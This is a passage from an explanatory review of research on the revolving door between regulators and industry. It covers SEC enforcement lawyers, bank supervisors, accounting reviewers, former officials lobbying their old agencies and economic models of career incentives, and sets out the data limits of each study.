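It is also unclear how much one trial lawyer can influence a case. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that SEC staff work closely together and answer to several levels of review, which leaves little room to trade favours for jobs. They worry more about the directors who run the SEC's main operations and set their priorities, a group that deHaan and colleagues didn't study. But Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026), in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, find that the supervising attorney accounts for 18–28% of the variation in monetary sanctions after adjusting for case characteristics, compared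 with 6–9% for the SEC's chair and regional office together. Both accounts could be right if discretion increases with rank.

### Cases the SEC never brought

An official who wants to favour a company can go easy on it in court, but she can also drop the investigation or choose administrative proceedings, which tend to bring milder penalties. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated and decided not to charge, so the study can't include those decisions.

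This gap could make a lenient lawyer look tough. Suppose two lawyers each investigate ten companies, five for serious fraud and five for minor errors. One sues all ten and charges the chief executives in the five serious cases. The other drops four minor cases and one serious case because the companies use law firms she would like to join. She sues the remaining five and charges the chief executives in the four serious cases. On the court record, she has charged chief executives in 80% of her cases, compared with 50% for her colleague, even though she dropped half of her investigations.

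James Kidney, who spent most of his career at the SEC, made a similar complaint in his retirement speech. *Retiring SEC Lawyer*, an article from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes him saying that officials could get back to Wall Street by acting tough "if you pick your targets carefully". He blamed career-minded senior officials for pursuing easy targets and avoiding risky cases against powerful defendants.

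One detail in the data fits his complaint. The companies sued by lawyers who later joined law firms were typically about a third smaller than those sued by their colleagues. Companies sued by lawyers who joined firms with two or more defences were less than half the size of those sued by colleagues. These cases weren't necessarily trivial, because the share prices of companies sued by leavers had fallen further when the misconduct came to light. The main estimates also adjust for company size. It is unclear whether these lawyers chose smaller targets or their managers assigned them. *Gender Gaps at the SEC* (2017) found that assignments differed between men and women in the SEC's enforcement division.

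deHaan and colleagues tried an indirect test for favours at this earlier stage. When a scandal attracts a lot of press coverage, the SEC has little choice but to bring charges, so a lawyer who wants to help the company has to do it through milder penalties. They compared the quarter of cases with the most coverage to the rest and found no statistically significant difference in how tough the future specialists were. The estimates are so imprecise, however, that the test can't rule out much. In the heavily covered cases, the link between joining a specialist firm and tougher enforcement was about 70% weaker for damages and for charges against chief executives, but more than twice as strong for criminal proceedings. The test also can't detect favours in obscure cases, which would be the easiest to drop unnoticed.

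POGO's *Revolving Regulators* reports that the SEC's inspector general identified several cases in which the revolving door appeared to help prevent enforcement, including cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme. According to Wyatt, in 2012 the SEC barred a former investigator from representing clients before the agency for a year because he had investigated Stanford Financial, the company behind the $7 billion fraud, and later worked for it.

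If three or four of the 103 lawyers who left for law firms had done serious favours, the group's average would hardly change, but a single favour might allow an enormous fraud to continue. The working paper acknowledges that its results can't exclude favouritism by individual lawyers. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* adds that the study left out much of the SEC's other work, including its regulation of Wall Street and the relief it grants to specific companies.

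### Newer evidence on leavers and their employers

Chen and colleagues have much better data on attorneys' careers than earlier researchers had, covering about 4,500 SEC attorneys from 1996 to 2023. They estimate that the most common type of attorney position pays $164,000 a year more in the private sector. Democrats outnumber Republicans four to one at the SEC, but Republicans are more likely to leave, and their decisions about leaving depend more on pay. When the SEC raised attorneys' pay by more than 30% in 2001–2002, departures fell more among Republicans than among Democrats.

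The people who leave therefore differ from their colleagues in their politics and in how much they care about money. Chen and colleagues also find that sanctions are on average $10.7 million higher when the supervising attorney and the defendant have opposing politics, and defendants tend to be more conservative than SEC attorneys. If leavers are more often Republican, politics alone should make them a little more lenient, so the 2015 study may have underestimated how much the prospect of future jobs made them tougher. This is speculative, since the two studies cover different periods and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether future jobs affect enforcement.

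Law firms' demand for tough regulators may also depend on their clients. *SEC Enforcement Lawyers Face Fallout as Crypto Industry Pushes Back* describes reports that some firms refused to interview or hire former SEC lawyers because of the agency's aggressive stance on cryptocurrency. But demand doesn't seem to have collapsed more widely. Shortly before the second Trump administration took office, Securities Docket reported that law firms were still keen to hire SEC enforcement lawyers, even though a recruiter had never seen so many of them looking to leave.

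The types of firm that hire SEC lawyers also cast doubt on the human capital hypothesis. Firms that sue companies on behalf of investors need people who can prove fraud too, but ProMarket suggests that far fewer people move between the SEC and these firms than between the SEC and defence firms. Defence firms may pay better, or they may want skills other than litigation, such as knowing how to persuade the SEC to drop a case.

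## Bank supervisors: job flows, complex rules and staff retention

A bank may hire one of its supervisors only because that person understands the rules. If so, supervisors don't need to please banks or beat them in court to get a job at one. But supervisors might come to prefer rules so complicated that banks have to pay for help with them.

Several agencies supervise American banks, including the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and state banking departments. Their examiners inspect a bank's records, question its managers and rate its condition from 1 (best) to 5. A bank rated 1 or 2 usually faces only private requests for improvement. A worse rating often leads to a public order, which may restrict the bank's growth or force it to sell assets.

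Researchers rarely see the ratings because they are confidential. Examiners also work in teams, so it is hard to know who made a decision. They may deal with the same bank for years, whereas patent applications reach patent examiners more or less at random. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026) describes a 2024 study of the FDIC's case managers, who have important powers over large banks but no limit on how long they stay with one. The Fed and the OCC had policies for rotating people in similar posts every five years. A generous rating from someone who has known a bank for a decade could be due to ambition, friendship or a good understanding of the bank.

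### Careers from public CVs

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, avoided the secrecy around supervisors' decisions by studying where supervisors worked. The main government survey of workers included only about two financial examiners a year, so in 2013 they turned to a professional networking website and collected the CVs of people who had ever worked for a US bank regulator. After removing duplicates, they had 34,064 people. For each year from 1988 to 2013, they recorded whether each person worked for a regulator, worked in the private sector, was studying or was unemployed. They also collected CVs from a comparison group who had worked for the same private employers but never for a bank regulator.

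The sample misses some people and includes others who have little to do with supervision. Retired people rarely post CVs, and Pathe (2014), in *Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street*, doubted that the most senior people do either. Former FDIC head Sheila Bair's profile omitted her latest job and most of her career. About 60% of the profiles came from the Fed, and the search included anyone who had worked there, not just examiners. "Private sector" covers any private employer, so a programmer who left the Fed for a software company counts as part of the revolving door.

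In a typical year, about 9% of the regulators' sample moved between a regulator and the private sector, while about 20% of the comparison group changed jobs. Moves out of regulation followed the business cycle. Before the 2008 financial crisis, about 3 to 3.5% of the sample left a regulator for the private sector in a normal year, and a recession reduced this by about 1.35 percentage points. After 2007, agencies also hired heavily to deal with the crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act, the long financial reform law that followed it. More people left regulators when banks in their state were profitable, and more joined when loans were going bad. According to Pathe, Seru was most surprised by how closely the revolving door followed ordinary supply and demand for jobs.

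### Joining and leaving when enforcement is intense

Lucca and his colleagues then examined how these moves change when regulators crack down. On the quid pro quo view, banks reward leniency, so they should hire fewer people from agencies that are being strict. On the regulatory schooling view, banks are buying knowledge of the rules, so when enforcement is intense, more people should join regulators to learn the rules, and more of those who already know them should leave to sell that knowledge.

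To measure enforcement, Lucca and colleagues counted the most severe orders that each federal agency issued in each state and year. These were cease-and-desist orders, directives to banks with too little capital, and moves to suspend or end a bank's deposit insurance. They estimate that ten extra orders are associated with a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the yearly chance that someone in the sample joins a regulator, and of 0.4 points in the chance that someone leaves one for the private sector. Those chances averaged about 4% and 3%. The results were similar when they compared different states in the same year, so national booms and recessions can't explain them.

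Lucca and colleagues conclude that this is the opposite of what quid pro quo predicts and broadly fits regulatory schooling. They also call the evidence "admittedly naïve", and in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), their summary for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they warn readers not to treat it as conclusive. The schooling idea came from the journal's editor, so it may have been proposed to explain results they already had.

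### What job moves can't show

The rise in hiring is weak evidence for schooling. When banks are in trouble, agencies issue more orders and need more staff, while banks cut jobs. People may join agencies because there are vacancies, without planning to sell their knowledge later. The number of orders is also an imperfect measure of strictness, since directives to undercapitalised banks depend on how much capital a bank has. A high count may mostly mean that a state has many troubled banks.

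The rise in departures is more relevant but much smaller, and some of it may come from how departures were measured. Lucca and colleagues counted them as a share of everyone in the sample, including people who weren't working for a regulator at the time. If agencies have recently grown, more people can leave, so departures can rise even if each employee is no more likely to go. Banks under orders also urgently need people who can deal with regulators, and they might hire an examiner for her knowledge of the rules, her reputation for rigour or her friends at the agency.

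Favours could produce the same pattern. Suppose a regulator's office normally issues five severe orders a year, but issues 20 in a bad year. That year, two supervisors persuade their colleagues to spare two other banks, then go to work for those banks. Enforcement and departures have risen, as schooling predicts, but both people who left did favours for their next employers. A bank also has more reason to seek a favour when regulators are issuing many orders.

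The study is therefore evidence against the simplest version of quid pro quo, in which banks stop hiring from an agency when it becomes stricter. It can't show whether any individual supervisor was strict or lenient.

### Evidence from confidential ratings

A few researchers have had access to the ratings themselves. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings given by federal and state supervisors, who were legally required to take turns examining the same banks, and finds that state supervisors were more lenient. A 2013 version of the study attributes this to concern for the local economy and differences in staff and money, and finds no support for the revolving door as a cause. It also reports that state regulators lost more people to the private sector when they gave harsher ratings. This agrees with the CV study, but Lucca, Seru and Trebbi worked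 on both, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Individual examiners influence the Fed's ratings of banks. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's past ratings, its finances and market data, which explained 70–80% of the variation. Some of the rest came from private information, since examiners departed further from the prediction when they worked on site or had their office near the bank. But some examiners were consistently tougher than others. An examiner who was one grade harsher than predicted with some banks tended to be about a quarter of a grade harsher with others.

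These differences affect how banks behave. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets shrank by 5.9%. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) also found that tougher examiners cause banks to raise capital and cut lending for years. A bank would therefore have good reason to want a lenient examiner, and examiners have enough discretion to be lenient.

Job-seeking doesn't explain the timing of the leniency very well. The Fed's ratings were most lenient, relative to the predictions, during the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors had fewer chances to leave. Patent examiners, by contrast, were most generous to their future employers in years when firms were hiring. But supervisors may have had other reasons to avoid downgrading banks in a crisis, and Beyhaghi and colleagues also report leniency before the bank failures of 2023.

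A better test would link each examiner's ratings to her next employer, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. Even the FDIC would have struggled to do this with its own examiners. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC had no process for collecting information on where departing examiners were going to work, which it needed to decide when to check an examiner's past work for signs of lost independence.

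### The cost of complicated rules

Regulatory schooling gives supervisors a reason to prefer complicated rules, though not a reason to be soft on banks. Suppose two versions of a rule limit risk equally well, but a bank's own staff could apply one in a day, while the other requires a specialist. A supervisor who hopes to become that specialist would benefit from the second version. Banks would bear the extra cost and probably pass some of it on to their customers. This self-interest would be hard to spot, because the agency would look tough and the industry would complain.

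Most examiners have limited power to act on this incentive because they supervise banks and don't write the rules. Lucca and colleagues treat the two jobs together. An examiner can ask for more paperwork, but she can't lengthen a law such as the Dodd-Frank Act. The danger is greater among senior officials and the people who draft rules.

Some evidence on senior officials fits the schooling view. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, traced the careers of heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who had worked in the private sector both before and after the job issued more regulation, enforced it more strictly and oversaw more complex rules than their peers. Duchin and colleagues think these officials were building up expertise and a reputation to sell later. Companies may also be keener to hire the head of an agency whose rules were already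 complex.

Kalmenovitz also worked on a study of federal payroll records that points the other way. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) summarises its results. Federal employees who earn more than a certain amount face restrictions on later jobs, and an unusual number of employees earn just under that amount. The payroll study found that revolving-door regulators started fewer enforcement actions and issued rules that cost less to comply with. Lower compliance costs might mean that the rules were lax or just well designed, but they are not what regulatory schooling predicts. Rank may explain the difference between the two studies, since an agency head can build a public reputation for toughness in a way that a junior official can't. Neither study was specifically about bank supervisors.

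### How long supervisors stay

Lucca and colleagues are more worried about agencies losing skilled staff. They estimate that 88% of people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008. They also found that the median stay was six years, and that people with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others.

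The fall from 88% to 64% may be exaggerated. Both figures come from a straight line that the researchers fitted to all the starting years. After they adjusted for education and seniority, the line fell by about 18 points over the two decades instead of 24. Some of the decline could also come from people forgetting short jobs or leaving them off their CVs. Someone who spent a year at the Fed in 1988 might well have left it off a CV by 2013, while someone who did so in 2008 would probably still have listed it. Such omissions would make the early starters seem more likely to stay than they were.

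The finding about education has a similar problem, because the researchers used the highest degree on each CV, regardless of when the person earned it. A research assistant who left the Fed after two years to do a doctorate would count as a highly educated employee with a short stay. The Fed may have lost someone promising, but that person did not yet have a doctorate.

Agencies also lose people for reasons other than better-paid jobs. Alix reports in *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* that the FDIC's staff shrank by 20% in 2025, largely because of the Trump administration's restructuring of the government. In a 2026 survey, 35% of bank leaders said their latest examiner was less experienced than those in previous years.

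### Should supervisors be free to join the banks they supervised?

In her 2012 book, which Pathe quotes, Bair called for "a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated". She wanted financial regulation to become a lifelong career, like diplomacy. A supervisor who could never work for a bank would have no reason to impress it, and the public wouldn't have to guess at her motives. Federal law imposes only a one-year wait, and only in some cases. In 2014 Bair joined the board of the Spanish bank Santander, and critics pointed to her earlier stance.

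Seru told Pathe that closing the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that depend on a steady supply of talent. Lucca and colleagues say only that tighter restrictions could make it harder to recruit and keep good people unless agencies also changed other incentives. Their data can't settle this because they show how long people stayed under the existing rules. A ban might persuade some supervisors to stay longer and discourage others from joining.

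The ban would also restrict senior officials more than examiners. An examiner who had spent her career on two banks would lose two possible employers, while the head of the FDIC, which supervises about 3,300 institutions, would lose a large part of the industry. Most examiners could still use their knowledge at other banks or consultancies, so the ban would do little to discourage needlessly complex rules. It might not end favouritism either, since patent examiners were also generous to firms near the one that eventually hired them.

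## Officials who arrive from industry, and former officials who lobby their old office

An accountant who leaves Deloitte for the SEC and stays until she retires has no future employer to please. The studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers would count her as a stayer. She may still go easy on Deloitte's work because she trusts it. She may also listen more patiently to a former SEC colleague who phones on behalf of a client than she would to a stranger. Neither favour depends on hoping for a job, so researchers can't detect it from data on where officials go next. They need to know where officials came from and who represents the companies they deal with.

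### Reviewing a former employer's clients

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance checks the accounts that listed companies publish. If something looks wrong, the reviewers write to the company with questions, and the company may then correct its accounts. Many reviewers are accountants who used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most listed companies. A reviewer may therefore be checking accounts that her old firm approved.

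*Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) used freedom of information requests to collect the career histories of more than 250 of these accountants, and studied over 19,000 reviews. It calls a reviewer "connected" if her former employer audited the company under review. The tie is indirect because she is reviewing her old firm's client, not the firm.

McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* gives results from the published version of the study, which uses 14 years of employment records. To find out what reviewers missed, the researchers looked at accounts known to contain an error because the company later published a corrected version, called a restatement. Teams with no connected reviewer flagged the error 32% of the time, compared with 16 to 19% for teams that included one, depending on team size.

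These figures imply a fall of 41 to 50%, but Kubic and colleagues put it at about 30% in their 2024 summary. Statistical adjustments or changes between versions may explain the gap. Even 30% is a large fall. The test has an advantage over those based on patent grants or penalties because everyone now agrees that the accounts were wrong, though it leaves out errors that nobody found.

The SEC seems to know about the problem. According to McCombs School of Business, reviewers in their first year had a 3% chance of being assigned a company their old firm had audited. In the second year the chance rose to 25%, roughly what one might expect if managers ignored the connection, since four firms do most of the audits. If managers instead gave connected reviewers the hardest cases because those reviewers knew the auditor's methods, that could explain some of the missed errors.

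### Loyalty, trust or blind spots

A reviewer with ties to the firm might miss an error because she doesn't want to embarrass her old colleagues. She might also trust the firm's methods because she used them herself, or overlook the same things as the auditor because she and the auditor had the same training.

Kubic and colleagues found that connected reviewers were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that later needed correcting, and that when they did ask, their comments were less likely to lead to a restatement. A blind spot could explain the missing questions, but it doesn't explain well why comments on the right part of the accounts were less effective. These reviewers may have accepted weak answers out of loyalty, or because the answers described how their old firms had always done things. The results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

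The effect is strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then fades. It is also weaker among reviewers who had other jobs between the accounting firm and the SEC. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* attributes the fading to old professional identities giving way to new norms. But loyalty, trust and blind spots could also fade with time, as friends leave the old firm and its methods change.

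Toynbee also stresses that the bias appears even when reviewers have no financial incentive, but this is hard to be sure of. Her own article mentions tax lawyers from the Big Four who joined the US Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their clients and then returned to their old firms with promotions. Some SEC reviewers may also hope to go back, and that hope would probably fade over the years too. Comparing reviewers who later returned to their old firms with those who never did would help settle the question.

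The study isn't an argument against hiring from industry, since its comparison group includes people from rival accounting firms. Someone from KPMG may be very good at spotting errors that Deloitte missed. The SEC also has few other places to recruit. According to NACD's *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting*, by a former visiting fellow at the SEC, six firms audit more than 90% of major listed companies. AI safety institutes that recruit evaluators from frontier labs have a similarly narrow choice. Kubic suggests only that new arrivals wait more than one year before reviewing their old firm's clients.

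Evidence about more senior arrivals is mixed. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, cite two studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. Gormley (1979) found that decisions were more likely to favour broadcasters when the commission had recruited from the industry, but Cohen (1986) found that commissioners' industry backgrounds did little to explain their votes. Duchin and colleagues found that agency heads who had moved between sectors were stricter, but an official who is strict with an industry might still be lenient with a former employer.

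A 2012 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether an official is loyal to his old industry or just finds its arguments convincing. According to POGO, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, failed to tighten the rules on money market funds because three of the five commissioners opposed her. One of them, Luis Aguilar, was a Democrat who often took the toughest line on regulation, but he had also been an executive at Invesco, a fund manager that opposed the plan. Invesco's team met privately with Aguilar and with no other commissioner, and his public statement closely followed the industry's arguments. Aguilar replied that his background only gave him knowledge, that he had opposed the industry on another issue, and that Invesco's leaders had changed since he left a decade earlier.

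### Counting former officials

Former SEC staff must file a statement if they plan to represent someone before the agency within two years of leaving. POGO obtained the statements for 2001 to 2010 and counted at least 1,949 from 419 people, one of whom filed 46. The count understates how often former staff represent people before the SEC, because nobody has to file after two years. Former staff can also advise new colleagues on whom to contact and what to argue without filing, as long as they don't contact the agency themselves.

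However, a statement records only a plan to represent someone. In an earlier report on the filings for 2006 to 2010, POGO noted that the vast majority included an assurance that the person hadn't worked on the matter while at the SEC. The counts show that contact is common but don't measure its results.

POGO therefore also looked at companies that had won special treatment from the SEC, and checked who had made the request.

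| What the SEC allowed | Years | Cases | Requests involving former SEC staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping fast-track rights to sell securities, despite a fraud case | 2006–2012 | 64 | at least 35 |
| Keeping a shortcut for small securities offerings, despite an enforcement action | 2003–2012 | 100 | 40 |
| Continuing to serve mutual funds, despite an enforcement action | 2009–2012 | 23 | at least 16 |
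| Exemptions from the law on investment companies | 2011–2012 | 158 | 58 |
| Propping up money market funds during the financial crisis | 2007–2009 | 69 | 28 |

All 64 of these requests succeeded, and former staff made 35 of them, or 55%. If former staff also made 55% of the requests that failed, these figures would show no advantage. POGO acknowledges that other lawyers win these waivers too. It worries more that officials who used to make such requests, or expect to make them one day, will come to see them as normal.

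### Answering the SEC's letters

A better test compares former officials with other lawyers doing the same job. When the SEC's reviewers question a company's accounts, the company often asks outside lawyers to help it reply, and some of those lawyers used to work at the SEC. They might persuade their old colleagues to back down or their clients to comply. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, took the second view in 2005, saying that people with regulatory backgrounds become "good proselytes for lawful behavior".

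Shen and Tan (2023), in *The SEC revolving door and comment letters*, collected the backgrounds of 1,384 lawyers who handled companies' comment letter exchanges with the SEC between 2005 and 2016. They matched exchanges involving a former SEC lawyer with exchanges that didn't involve one but had similar lawyers, law firms, companies and SEC letters. They measured how much each company negotiated by the length of the exchange and the number of letters and rounds, and also recorded whether the company amended its filings.

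Companies with a former SEC lawyer negotiated more, and their odds of making an amendment were about 32% lower. The effect came mainly from lawyers who had left the SEC recently, which suggests that it depends on knowing people who still work there. Recent leavers also know more about the SEC's current thinking, so expertise may play a part. Either way, this is evidence that the companies resisted the SEC, not that they complied better. It fits deHaan and colleagues' finding that the SEC collected less money when the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers.

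Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Older and larger companies with a history of litigation are more likely to hire former SEC lawyers. A company determined to fight might hire one and also refuse to amend, no matter who represented it.

It is also unclear whether investors lost anything. If the lawyers had persuaded the SEC to overlook serious errors, some of those errors should have surfaced later. In *Individual Lawyers, the SEC Revolving Door, and Comment Letters*, an early draft with a smaller sample, Shen and Tan (2018) found no link between the lawyers' involvement and restatements or litigation over the next two years. They took this as a sign that the lawyers' influence lasts, but the SEC may have been asking for changes that didn't matter much. Only about 174 of the draft's 2,288 exchanges involved a former SEC lawyer, which is too few to rule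 out a modest rise in restatements, since those are rare.

### Winning government contracts

Emery and Faccio studied a much larger group, 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018. In a typical year, about half of the companies had at least one such person who had worked for one of 187 federal agencies. Emery and Faccio looked at whether these hires helped companies win contracts from their former agencies. This measures how an agency behaves as a customer, which may differ from how it behaves as a regulator.

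After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring someone who had left the agency longer ago made no difference. That doesn't mean the advantage disappears after two years, because half of the people in this second group had been gone for at least 14 years.

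Emery and Faccio conclude that companies hire former officials mainly for their knowledge, but their definition of knowledge includes personal connections. It covers both a former official who knows how to write a good bid and one who knows whom to call, so the study can't separate expertise from influence.

The later changes to these contracts are more troubling. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract after hiring a former official, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger, so the government seems to have paid for whatever the former officials contributed. The extra renegotiation was concentrated in simpler contracts, not in the complex ones where one would expect it if companies had hired the officials to help with difficult projects.

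Companies were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire, as they would be if officials did favours for future employers. In one case, Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, received a nine-month prison sentence for inflating the price of a lease of Boeing aircraft before she joined the company. Emery and Faccio doubt that such deals explain the wider pattern, partly because it wasn't linked to the most powerful officials. This isn't very reassuring, since the patent examiners who favoured their future employers were junior staff. Another possible explanation is that a company that has just won a contract may hire someone from the agency to help carry it out.

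Emery and Faccio call their main findings descriptive. They adjust for changes at each company and each agency, and for the long-term relationship between the two. They can't adjust for a company's decision to seek more work from a particular agency, which might lead it to submit more bids and hire a former official at the same time.

### Hiring former regulators to reduce risk

The evidence that companies hire former officials to improve their own conduct is better in finance. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied executives at financial firms between 2001 and 2015, including former employees of the Fed, the SEC and the FDIC. When a firm announced hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors evidently expected the firm to benefit, but they might have expected either expertise or favours.

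The firms became safer after hiring former regulators. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific volatility in their share prices fell by about 7.5% of its average level. They also had less debt relative to their size. Firms with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. Risk didn't fall when firms hired executives with no regulatory experience, or people from agencies that didn't regulate them.

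This looks like better risk management, but the new executive may not have caused it. Shive and Forster found that firms became no safer when their chief executives gained regulatory experience by winning election to the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank. Firms probably hire a former regulator when they have already decided to reduce risk, perhaps because their regulator asked them to. Audit firms may have had a similar motive. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) reports that the firms began hiring many staff from the board that inspects them after a run of poor inspections in the early 2010s, ostensibly to learn how to comply better.

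Shive and Forster found little evidence that regulators took fewer actions against a firm, or fined it less, in the two years before and after it hired a former regulator. They had data only on public enforcement, and concluded that any exchange of favours is not flagrant. If a regulator favoured a former colleague's bank in a confidential rating, their data would not show it.

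## Why the findings differ: what the next employer rewards

A company may hold an unfavourable decision against the official who made it, but some other companies may be impressed by her work. One strict decision can therefore hurt her chances of a job at that company and improve them at others. The rent-seeking hypothesis is about the company she decided against, while the human capital hypothesis is mostly about the others.

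A simple formula combines the two effects:

Change in expected job offers = *a*(*N* − 1) − *b*

Here *N* is the number of employers the official might realistically work for, including the firm the decision is about. The strict decision raises her chance of an offer from each of the other employers by *a* and lowers her chance at that firm by *b*. An official who thinks only of her career should be strict if the result is positive and lenient if it is negative.

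In an example with invented numbers, a strict finding about a firm lowers the chance of a job offer from that firm by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of an offer from each other employer by 1 point.

| Illustrative situation | Gain at other employers | Loss at the firm concerned | Change in expected offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 employers | 0.19 | 0.05 | +0.14 |
| 6 employers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
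| 4 employers | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 20 employers, half of the others learn of the finding | 0.095 | 0.05 | +0.045 |
| 20 employers, none of the others learn of it | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With these numbers, an official gains from being strict only if there are more than six employers in total. If half of the employers other than the firm concerned never hear about the finding, there must be more than 11. If none of them hear about it, the official never gains, however many there are, because the firm itself always knows what the official decided.

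The number of potential employers depends on the official as well as the industry. A patent examiner who will only live in Chicago can ignore law firms in Boston. An official who could work in another industry has less to fear from the firms she oversees. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that 495 directors and executives of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, came from government, and that only 128 stayed in the sector they had worked in as officials. These are very senior people, though, and junior specialists probably have fewer options.

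The type of employer affects both *a* and *b*. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has little reason to resent an SEC lawyer who is tough on another firm's client, and tough enforcement brings it business. A company that hires a former official to get its calls returned may care more about her friendships than her skill. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of the two an employer is paying for.

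Discretion makes both effects larger, because nobody admires or resents an official for a decision she had no choice about. But it doesn't determine whether the next employer rewards strictness or leniency.

An official can also treat firms differently. Suppose she decides one case for each of 20 firms. If she is strict with all of them rather than lenient with all of them, her chance of being hired rises by 14 points at each firm, because each sees 19 strict decisions about others and one about itself. If she makes an exception for the firm she most wants to join, her chance rises by 19 points there and by 13 at every other firm. She would still be strict on average, so a study that measured only her average would support the human capital hypothesis, while a study of how she treated that one firm would support the rent-seeking hypothesis.

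The formula is crude because it counts offers, although an official can accept only one, and treats all jobs as equally attractive. If an official valued a job at the firm concerned four times as much as any other, losing 5 points there would outweigh gaining 19 points spread over the other employers. The formula also ignores every motive except getting a job. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that even public-spirited officials may make poor decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Her data on state utility regulators and electricity companies in the United States fit this idea and not the capture hypothesis. Some leniency may therefore be a way to avoid complaints rather than to win a job.

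### What the economic models assume

Economists have modelled these incentives more carefully, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume employers want and what officials can hide.

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) provided the model behind the study of SEC lawyers. In that model, officials work harder because firms want to hire qualified people, which is a reason for *a* in the formula to be large.

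Che also allows for secret deals between officials and firms and finds that the government may benefit from tolerating some of them. An official who has found nothing wrong has nothing to trade, so the hope of a deal gives her a reason to investigate harder, and when a deal falls through, the government learns what she found. In an invented example, the hope of a deal raises her chance of finding a violation from 30% to 80%, and half of the attempted deals fail. The government then learns of 40% of violations instead of 30%, though it would learn of none if every deal succeeded.

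This argument is weaker for jobs than for bribes. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a firm's past hiring shows officials that it rewards leniency, so they don't have to negotiate a deal that might collapse. That makes collusion easier to sustain, which is a reason to expect a large *b*.

However, De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make an official's permission to join industry depend on what she reported than to ban such moves. Under a ban, industry would lose people whose expertise it could use, and agencies might have to pay higher salaries because officials could no longer look forward to a well-paid second career. A government might instead let an official join a firm only if she had reported against it. Leniency would then rule out the job she wanted, which would reverse the effect of *b*.

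Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, studies a different problem: how to persuade a regulated company to invest. A utility that builds a power station can't get its money back if the regulator then sets prices too low. Salant models the relationship as a repeated game in which each side responds to the other's past actions. If managers and regulators all serve fixed terms that end together, neither side can reward or punish the other afterwards, so the company has very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later industry jobs for regulators can give both sides a reason to cooperate, which can improve the company's performance.

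In Salant's model, goodwill between a regulator and a company can benefit the public in industries where underinvestment is the main danger. The result is much less reassuring if the official's job is to find faults that the company would prefer to keep quiet.

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) explains who works in banking and who in regulation without relying on favours or displays of toughness. It assumes that people differ in ability and choose between the two careers, and that regulation has attractions of its own, such as public service or the chance to learn. The model predicts that bankers will on average be more skilled than regulators, and that banks will draw the best people away during financial booms, when misbehaviour also increases. In an extended version, young regulators build up skills and the best of them move to banks in mid-career.

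If Bond and Glode are right, leavers may have better records than stayers because of a selection effect, which the formula doesn't cover. Their model also explains how regulation could get worse in booms without favouritism, but not why patent examiners in good years were especially generous to the firms that later hired them.

### Credit-rating analysts as a test

Testing the formula requires measuring skill and favouritism separately in the same people. Credit ratings make this possible. A rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and analysts often leave rating agencies to work for companies or banks whose debt they have rated. Researchers can compare a rating with later events to see how accurate it was, and with other agencies' ratings of the same debt to see how generous it was.

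Rating agencies are private firms, usually paid by the companies whose debt they rate, so an analyst may be generous because her current employer wants to keep a client. She also can't fine anyone or ban anything, although her ratings affect what investors buy and at what price.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left to work for firms they had rated. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in the analysts' ratings over time with changes in other agencies' ratings. If an analyst had always rated a company one notch above the other agencies, and then rated it two notches above shortly before joining it, the extra notch would count as inflation. The original one-notch gap, which could reflect an honest difference of opinion, would cancel out.

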